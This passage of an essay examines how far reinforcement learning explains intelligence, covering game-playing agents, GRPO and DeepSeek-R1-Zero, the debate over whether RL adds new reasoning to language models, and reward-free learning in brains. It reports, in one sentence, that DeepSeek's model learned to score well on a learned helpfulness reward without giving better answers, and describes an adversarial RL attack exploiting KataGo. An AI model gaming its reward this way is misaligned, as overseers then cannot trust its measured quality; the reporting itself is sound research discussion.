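| MuZero | None | Learned | One game |
| AlphaStar | Human games | None | StarCraft II, as one of three races |
| OpenAI Five | None | None | Dota 2 with 17 characters |
| AdA | None | None | Many tasks in one kind of world |
| DreamerV3 | None | Learned, for practice | One task |
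| DiscoRL | None | None | One game, but the learning rule carries over |

Most of these methods are much more general than the agents they produce. *Learning to Play* calls it surprising that one design could master chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each game. A network's skill can also be fragile. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues raised the paddle slightly in the Atari game Breakout, and an agent that had mastered the original game scored far worse.

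Even highly skilled agents can have weaknesses. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) used RL to train an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into a position that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but people could learn its strategy and use it to beat KataGo.

### Rung by rung

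The first task on Loosemore's ladder is balancing a stick, which reinforcement learning can do without difficulty. In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen's PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from less than 20 seconds of experience.

His next step is a model helicopter, and he was about right that a PC would be enough for it. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone in simulation for about 50 minutes on a desktop computer, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They used reward to train only the flight controller. A separately trained vision system found the gates, and they used data from real flights to correct the simulator.

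Loosemore specified tens of thousands of processor cores for Go and Atari. AlphaZero's training used thousands of chips, but the computation needed fell quickly. David Wu, who built KataGo, reported in 2019 that it had overtaken a leading open-source program after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about one-fiftieth of the computation of comparable systems. Some features specific to Go helped it. Setting a single requirement for each rung is misleading because the computation needed depends on the method as well as the task.

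Josh Merel and colleagues (2020) used reward to train a simulated rat with a realistic body to jump over gaps, search a maze, escape from hilly ground and tap a ball twice with the right timing. An artificial rat had been expected to need more than all the processing power on Earth. In the real world, Takahiro Miki and colleagues (2022) took a four-legged robot on a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike. A person told it which way to go, and it finished without falling. Its controller had learned in simulation, where one network trained by reward taught another to manage with imperfect sensors.

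Neither machine can survive in the world as a rat can, finding its own food and avoiding predators for months. Researchers have achieved some of the abilities at this level with ordinary computing resources, but nobody has combined them.

No pure RL system has learned to cook a meal in a real kitchen. In 2024, a robot built by Zipeng Fu and colleagues learned to sauté shrimp by imitating people who had guided its arms. Cooking therefore doesn't require an infeasible amount of computing power, but this robot isn't evidence that RL alone could learn it. No agent without text pretraining has come close to holding a conversation and making plans with friends, either.

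In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore says that every success people cite involves a trivially simple system, such as a program that controls a double-jointed pendulum. One commenter replied that problems in AI stop looking hard once somebody solves them. Go, StarCraft and Dota are not trivial in the number of situations they contain or the skill they demand, but all three have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. If "trivial" means having these advantages, Loosemore's description still fits most of what these agents have achieved.

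### Silver's bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that agents trained this way could achieve much more. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that experience will become the main source of improvement and far outgrow the supply of human data. Agents would learn continually for months or years, using world models to predict the consequences of their actions. Silver and Sutton also suggest that rewards could come from measurements in the world. An agent helping someone get fitter, for example, might use their heart rate and hours of sleep.

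*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical reply to Silver and Sutton, agrees with them that powerful future systems will be RL agents more like MuZero than like language models. It strongly disputes their view that making such agents safe is straightforward.

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. In an interview relayed by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that gave AI a shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable source. AlphaZero is the best precedent, because it surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games. But AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours, while an agent that learns about a person's fitness has to wait for the person to sleep. Silver therefore needs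 either accurate simulators or agents that learn from far less experience.

Kahn reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, and that by September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Oh, who worked on DiscoRL, will run its RL research. In June the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Press reports up to September describe its staff, funding and aims, but no experiment or finished system. DiscoRL and the other results that support its approach come from its founders' time at DeepMind.

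### Oak Lab and the big world

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They explain their reasoning in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that Sutton had talked to about investing. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore can't learn everything in advance and has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

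Sutton and Javed apply the same argument to simulators. An interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers have to build these simulators and repair them whenever they are wrong. He wants an agent to learn its own model and correct it from experience.

MuZero learned a model and planned with it, which clearly contradicts Sutton's claim in the interview that nobody in the field has yet done so. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done it with abstractions the agent discovered for itself, is more defensible. MuZero plans one move at a time, whereas a person planning a flight to another city doesn't think about individual muscle movements.

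*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Sutton, proposes a way to build such abstractions. The agent constructs a feature, such as whether a cup is upright, and sets itself the task of achieving it. It learns a skill for doing this and a model of what the skill does, then plans with the skill as a single step. If this works, the agent will discover for itself the kind of routines that made the 20-press lock easy.

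Oak Lab also needs a network that can learn new things without losing old ones. Standard training usually applies one learning rate to every weight. Sutton's 1992 algorithm, IDBD, gives each weight its own rate, which rises when recent corrections to the weight keep going in the same direction and falls when they cancel out. Weights that respond only to noise therefore almost stop changing. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) reports that the lab's first research post extends this method to neural networks and that, in the lab's tests, it found real patterns where standard training learned noise. That would be useful for an agent, but the tests don't show that a whole agent works.

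Sutton and Javed have also published work on the big world hypothesis and on continual backprop, a method that keeps a network able to learn by regularly adding new units with random weights. Sutton calls the complete design a vision with "inklings" of how the steps could work. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware because storing the parameters alone would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

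Neither founder insists on pure RL. Javed doesn't object to pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton expects people to copy experienced robots instead of training each one from scratch. A copied robot would start with a lot of knowledge, so its success wouldn't directly test premise 1. For that, researchers would have to count all the experience of the robots it came from and check whether any of them had learned from human data.

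## What does reward training add to a language model?

The most general AI systems of 2026 are language models, which can do a much wider range of tasks than any of the game-playing systems. Developers pretrain them to predict text before training them with RL, so the question is how much of their ability comes from RL.

For tasks such as conversation, the reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, software can check each answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and most of the evidence about reasoning comes from it.

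### One update of GRPO

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate the value of a half-finished answer. GRPO avoids that expense by having the model write several answers to the same question and comparing their rewards. The advantage A of an answer with reward r is:

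A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to an algebra question and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

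The group mean plays the part of a prediction, so the advantage resembles a reward prediction error. A rare success has a larger effect than a common one:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore has the same difficulty as a learner at the 20-press lock.

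GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move the model. Let ρ (rho) be the answer's present probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm maximises the smaller of two quantities, ρ × A and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε (epsilon) is 0.2, a correct answer in the example can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so making it more than 20% more probable adds nothing further until the model writes new answers. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

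GRPO assigns credit crudely. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so rewarding a correct answer that contains a false step reinforces the false step too. The method relies on good steps appearing more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, over a very large number of answers.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known test of this approach. A model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without examples of reasoning written to teach it. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied GRPO to it directly. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. It wrote about 5.3 million answers during 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

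DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number. The average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%.

R1-Zero's answers also became much longer. It learned to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point suddenly began to write "wait" more often while reconsidering a step. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both scores and answer length jumped. Reward training therefore taught the model, among other things, to use more tokens on a problem.

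DeepSeek calls this "pure reinforcement learning", meaning only that the model was not trained on worked examples between pretraining and RL. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many passages of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select and improve.

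If a language model has a 15.6% chance of answering a training question correctly, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. A network with random weights would produce random tokens and practically never earn a reward.

The RL run raised the AIME score fivefold using about 4% as much computing time as V3's training. It took 512 chips about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same type for 55 days, or about 2.7 million chip-hours.

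R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the version it released to the public, DeepSeek alternated RL with training on examples. In the last stage, it added rewards from a network that had learned which answers are more helpful. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers, rose from 62% to 88%, while its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The model had already been through a lot of RL in mathematics, and most of the improvement in the last stage was in what the new reward measured.

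DeepSeek used that last kind of reward for only 400 updates, because with longer training the model learned to score well without giving better answers. The company says that scaling up RL remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, which no program can check reliably. This fits Loosemore's view that clear rewards are hard to find outside narrow tasks.

### Learning from another model's answers

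Models can also learn to reason through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek distilled R1's answers into a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and compared it with a model of the same size that it had trained by RL. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the research developed, the distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the RL-trained model scored 47.0%.

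A model can become good at mathematics without any RL of its own by learning to copy answers from R1, though R1 learned to produce those answers partly from reward. For a small model, this copying can work better than RL.

### Do models learn to solve new problems?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem:

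pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem with a 1% chance of success has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%.

Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that before RL, a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model would still solve only one.

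Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models in the mathematics tests had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

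A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model wrote at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 very difficult questions it solved, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of its 25. The pattern was similar in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass the tests. Some of the base models' correct answers were long and included the self-checking that DeepSeek had observed in R1-Zero.

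Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the RL-trained model's answers were according to the base model, and found them typical of answers the base model already tended to give. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell. Making the RL-trained model's answers as varied as the base model's reversed only part of that drop.

These results count against the idea that ordinary RL teaches a language model many new reasoning methods. But pass@256 isn't a good measure of how useful a model is, because someone without an answer key can't tell which of 256 answers to trust. A rise in pass@1 can therefore matter a great deal even if pass@256 falls. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

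### Evidence for new abilities

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tried longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on about 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. They also periodically replaced the reference copy so that the penalty for drifting from it wouldn't stop the model from changing. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The range of solvable problems tended to grow most where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests it didn't grow. The starting model had learned from R1's answers, so the result shows what RL can add to a model that can already reason.

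*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a model saved during pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that RL fails to expand a model's abilities when the model has already studied correct solutions to the same questions. This can't fully explain the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics experiments also started from base models. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal the reversal, which Yue and colleagues often saw only with more.

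*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can give a model new abilities by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so it would seem unable to solve it. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 35% of the time.

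This example also weakens a theoretical argument for a fixed limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that considers the dispute unresolved, cites a proof that these algorithms make no progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers. But a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the practical limit depends on how many attempts it gets. Training on easier problems can also raise the probability of success on harder ones.

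### Why the results differ

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that both sides may be right, because a model can learn to solve some problems through RL while losing the ability to solve others. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. The model made nearly all its gains on two difficult tests by the fifth pass. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

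Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If it gets one answer in eight right, its estimated chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost 100%. Further training on such a problem can't improve pass@256, but can make the model lose other methods that it needs for different problems. During the run, problems on which it got at least seven of eight answers right grew from 16% to 64% of the training.

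Chen and colleagues overstate this point slightly, because a single success can be luck. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will get at least one correct answer in eight about 4% of the time, yet its pass@256 on that problem is only about 72%. But Chen and colleagues also tested their explanation directly, by training only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. Such training can only discourage mistakes, since there are no correct answers to reinforce, and it raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's. In ordinary training, some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable.

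Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, looked for the cause in pretraining. They first taught a small network to classify images from an uneven set of examples. In one version with ten classes, the most common class would appear about 16 times as often as the rarest at the degree of imbalance they used. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct class. Coverage, measured by pass@k, shrank during RL in these pretrained networks but not in networks that started with random weights. Training on rare classes helped at first, but eventually the network forgot the common ones.

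Nguyen and colleagues found signs of the same effect in language models. They could often predict an RL-trained model's outputs by adding up the effects of the small changes to its weights, as if its internal features had stayed the same. A model whose features stay the same improves most on problems those features already suit. Longer training on hard problems can improve it further, but it may forget how to solve easier ones. It has little to forget on an unfamiliar task, which would explain why *ProRL* found gains on strange puzzles while other studies found losses in mathematics.

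*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives narrower evidence consistent with this account. It concludes that RL improved the model's arithmetic by changing its final outputs, not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

Researchers agree less about what developers should do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RL is risky for problems the base model solves only rarely, and recommends keeping the model's original behaviour on them. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains a correct one only about 8% of the time, so training on other problems can easily erase the rare solution before GRPO reinforces it. However, Chen and colleagues trained successfully on roughly this kind of problem. Their methods differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to state a general rule.

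The best-supported conclusion is that standard RL mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it gained in pretraining. RL can also create new abilities, especially when the training is long, the task is unfamiliar, and the model can already do the individual parts of the task.

### How returns grow with computing power

If reward training is valuable, developers will want to know how much they can gain from more of it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. One plots o1's AIME score against the computation used in RL training, and the other plots it against the computation used in answering, called inference.

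A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line climbs about half as steeply, Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL training. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 shows a similar trend, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

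Ord also argues that longer answers account for most of the improvement in reasoning models. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably developed from it. At the same answer length, the reasoning model did only somewhat better. Its larger gains came from answers about 30 times as long. But RL made the longer answers productive, so we can't simply subtract the effect of length from the contribution of the reward. R1-Zero learned to write at length without being instructed to, because longer reasoning earned more reward.

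In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that RL's gains come largely with longer answers, but added that RL also lets models complete some tasks that no amount of extra inference would have let them complete before. It considered the 10,000-fold estimate uncertain because the estimate comes from a few points on charts whose computing figures OpenAI had removed. The November 2025 version of Ord's paper partly answers this objection by reproducing an o1 chart with relative computing figures that match his reading. The estimate still relies on only a few points, almost all from one company.

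Epoch also expects RL to become more efficient. It cites a study of RL scaling in which a newer training method improved at more than twice the rate of GRPO, though the study used far less computation than OpenAI used for o1 and o3.

Reasoning models may need long answers, but the cost of a given ability is falling, by a factor of five to ten each year according to Epoch's estimate. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 matched that result with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the price. The real decline may be slower than benchmarks suggest, because small distilled models often do better on them than in ordinary use.

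Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic data in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, they found that a model's score R follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of RL computation C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches 40% after 1,000 chip-hours. If B is 1, it will reach about 56% after 10,000 chip-hours, and another 90,000 will raise it only to about 59.6%.

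Khatri and colleagues used this curve to predict the results of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its early stages. Some choices of method changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. A larger pretrained model also had a higher ceiling. The straight lines in OpenAI's charts are probably the middle of such a curve, so we can't use Ord's estimate to locate the ceiling. A ceiling for one model and one set of problems also isn't a limit on RL in general, since developers can change both.

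### The share of training that goes to RL

AI companies publish little about how much of their computing goes to RL. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models used only about 1% as much computation for RL as for pretraining, the same order of magnitude as the 4% for R1-Zero. The highest published figure comes from xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025, where a chart suggested that RL had used about as much computation as pretraining. In late 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but weren't far from it.

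At first, scaling up RL added little to the total computation used in training. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord therefore expects the period when RL brings gains for little extra computation to end, although better algorithms could delay this.

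RL can use half of a model's training computation and supply much less than half of what the model learns. Most of that computation goes to writing answers, and each answer provides very little information compared with the text in pretraining. But R1-Zero's AIME score shows that a small share of what a model learns can make a large difference on a particular task.

### Should reward come first or last?

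Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared intelligence to a cake in a 2016 talk. Unsupervised learning, which he later called self-supervised learning, was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. His reason was that rewards contain far less information than the data a model learns to predict. Developers of language models have broadly followed his recipe, though Grok 4's reinforcement learning seems to have used as much computing power as its self-supervised training.

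Seungwook Han and colleagues take the opposite view in *Position*, which proposes training a model to reason by RL from scratch. They argue that predicting text encourages a model to learn which words tend to occur together instead of the reasoning that produced them. In their view, later RL starts from these patterns and may never get beyond them. Their main precedent is AlphaZero, which succeeded without training on human games.

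To isolate the effect of human examples, Han and colleagues trained Go programs on a small 9 × 9 board. A program trained only by RL won every game against one that had imitated strong players. It also won 66% of its games against a program that had imitated people and then used RL with a penalty for departing from the imitated style, and 92% when that penalty was stronger. Much of the difference may therefore come from the penalty, and they accept that without it the two methods could eventually reach the same strategy.

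They also trained a small language model to recognise vectors at right angles. RL alone raised its score on new questions from 89% to 93%. Training on correct answers before RL raised the score on the training questions to 100%, but lowered the score on new ones to 80%. The answers contained no reasoning, so the model had learned to answer immediately and continued to do so during RL. This is good evidence that the wrong kind of example can interfere with RL. The experiment doesn't show much about the effect of removing pretraining, because all the versions started from the same pretrained model.

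Han and colleagues gave existing models the rules of obscure programming languages and asked them to write simple programs. The average score was 12% in one language and 29% in another, which suggests that the models' knowledge of ordinary programming didn't transfer well. But OpenAI's o1 did best overall, and the researchers think its RL training probably helped. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems.

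Han and colleagues admit that RL from scratch is infeasible in ordinary language, because there are too many possible token sequences to search. They propose starting with artificial puzzles that use far fewer tokens, then making the puzzles gradually harder and adapting the network to language. An external memory would supply knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that reasoning learned this way would transfer to language, and a badly chosen set of puzzles could restrict a model as much as human text does. So far, much more evidence supports LeCun's order.

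### A third kind of system

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Work of this length is far beyond reflexes, but we can't tell from a finished model's score how much RL contributed. We would also need the same model's score before RL, as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero.

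Reward can also affect a language model without changing its weights. In *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Kefan Song and colleagues gave a model a task, scored its answer, and put the answer and the score into the next prompt. When the task was to combine four numbers to make 24, the model's answers improved over repeated attempts, and it did worse when the researchers left out the scores. The model had learned from reward within a conversation, using an ability it already had from earlier training.

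Reward training adjusts a whole language model that another kind of learning has built, which makes it a third case alongside micro-RL and global RL. It is broader than micro-RL because it can change weights throughout the network and affects how the model plans, checks and explains its work. But it isn't global RL in Loosemore's full sense, since most of the model's knowledge came from predicting text and the model usually runs without receiving any reward after training.

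This arrangement supports Loosemore's premise that RL systems depend on the machinery around them. But he also claimed that this machinery becomes sophisticated only where researchers abandon the reward signal, and R1-Zero is a clear counterexample. DeepSeek used a simple reward to train one of the most sophisticated networks available at the time, and the model became far better at mathematics.

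## Is low-level adaptation a form of reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek used reward to change a whole language model. Loosemore's third premise concerns much smaller changes, such as those in a reflex or a single neuron. He argues that adaptation at this level need not be RL, and that we have little reason to care whether it is. He isn't entirely consistent about this, since *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* mentions "adaptive feedback loops" as a place where RL appears.

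To test the premise, we need a definition of RL that some kinds of adaptation fail to meet. Three criteria separate learning from reward from other ways of adapting:

1. The signal evaluates the system's output without showing how to correct it.
2. The signal depends on what the system did.
3. The system varies its output and keeps what pays.

The kitchen robot's grip controller meets all of these criteria, because it has to find the right force by trying several. A thermostat also responds to the effects of its own output, but it never has to experiment, because a reading two degrees below the target shows which way to correct the temperature.

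### Feature detectors without reward

Loosemore's guess is about the visual system's detectors for simple features. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to edges at a particular angle in one small part of the scene.

One mechanism that might build such detectors is Hebbian learning, in which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. On its own, this rule makes connections grow without limit. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, derived a version that avoids the problem. The neuron's output y is the weighted sum of its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and each weight changes like this:

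wᵢ ← wᵢ + α y (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

The term α y xᵢ is the Hebbian part. The rest weakens each connection in proportion to its strength and the square of the output.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the learning rate α is 0.1, and only the first input is active, with a value of 1. The output is 0.6. Oja's rule raises the first weight by 0.1 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.038 to 0.638 and lowers the second by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.029 to 0.771. The Hebbian part alone would raise the first weight to 0.66 and leave the second at 0.8. The full rule keeps the sum of the squared weights close to 1.

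Over many inputs, the weights settle on the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the inputs that varies most. If two inputs vary equally and usually rise and fall together, both weights end up near 0.71. The neuron's output affects each update, but nothing evaluates that output and the neuron doesn't try alternatives.

However, principal components are poor edge detectors. Olshausen and Field calculated the principal components of small patches from nature photographs in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). Most of the components spread across the whole patch and did not resemble the receptive field of any known neuron in the cortex.

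Olshausen and Field did much better with a sparse code, which describes each image with a few features out of a large set. Their program treats a patch as a sum of features, each multiplied by a coefficient a, and minimises:

E = reconstruction error + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the patch and the program's description of it, and λ (lambda) sets how much sparseness matters. S is the penalty for using a feature, which in one version is the size of its coefficient. Coefficients of 1 and 0 then have a total penalty of 1, while coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71 have a total penalty of 1.42, although the squares in each pair add up to about the same amount. Training therefore favours one feature that fits well over two that each fit partly.

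The program started with 192 random features and processed patches of 16 × 16 pixels about 400,000 times. By the end, most features were small edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and scale. The program received no reward, and it didn't need trial and error because calculus gives the change to every feature that reduces E.

The program also has two objectives, which fits Loosemore's suggestion that a low-level mechanism might improve several quantities at once. But the program adds them into a single number, so counting objectives is a poor way to distinguish RL from other kinds of adaptation.

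### The same corridors with and without water

Olshausen and Field showed that edge detectors can develop without reward, but they didn't show that brains build them this way. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, came closer to a direct test by changing the reward while keeping what mice saw the same. The mice ran through virtual corridors with different textures on the walls, such as leaves and circles. Four mice could get water in one of the corridors, and nine ran through the corridors without water.

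The researchers recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time. After training, many more neurons in the medial visual areas, which lie beyond the primary visual cortex, responded differently to the two corridors. This happened in both groups, but not in mice that had seen only striped walls. A signal that built up in expectation of reward appeared only in the mice that got water, in a different set of visual areas.

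Running may have been rewarding in itself, but it should have been equally rewarding in both corridors, so it could hardly have taught neurons to tell them apart. However, the mice were adults, and the share of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex barely changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the cortex learns new textures than about how edge detectors first form.

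Zhong and colleagues then tested whether learning without reward was useful. Mice that had run through the corridors for ten days without a water reward later learned faster which corridor contained water. Mice that had seen striped walls, or no corridors at all, could not tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water.

In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023), the artificial network that best matched activity in the mouse visual system had learned by a self-supervised method, without rewards or labels. This result independently supports this part of Loosemore's guess, although a good match doesn't prove that the cortex uses the same rule.

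### Reflexes, neurons and bacteria

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. If you touch a sea slug's siphon, it withdraws its gill, but the reflex weakens after several harmless touches. This change depends on repeated stimulation, not on the consequences of responding. The same weakening occurs at the connection between two of the reflex's neurons in a dish, where there is no gill to withdraw and so no energy to save by keeping it still. People also stop noticing a constant smell, which *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) uses as an everyday example of adaptation.

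In homeostatic plasticity, a neuron adjusts its connections to keep its average activity near a set level. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced neurons in a dish for two days and found that the connections between them grew stronger. When they made the neurons more active instead, the connections weakened. The signal depends on the neuron's own output, but it works like a thermostat, strengthening connections when activity is too low and weakening them when it is too high.

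Bacteria do something similar when they follow a chemical trail, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Their receptors respond to a change in concentration and then return to their resting activity. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* (2018) credits Yi and colleagues with showing that this depends on integral feedback, in which a correction m builds up for as long as there is an error:

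m ← m + k (a − a₀)

Here a is the receptors' activity, a₀ is their resting activity, and k sets the speed. A simplified version subtracts the correction directly from the activity. If a stimulus raises the activity 4 units above rest and k is 0.5, the error shrinks from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The error eventually disappears whatever the size of the stimulus, because m keeps changing until a returns to a₀.

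According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* (2020), this lets the bacterium *E. coli* sense nutrients over a wide range of concentrations by responding to relative changes. A rise from 100 to 110 therefore has about the same effect as a rise from 10 to 11.

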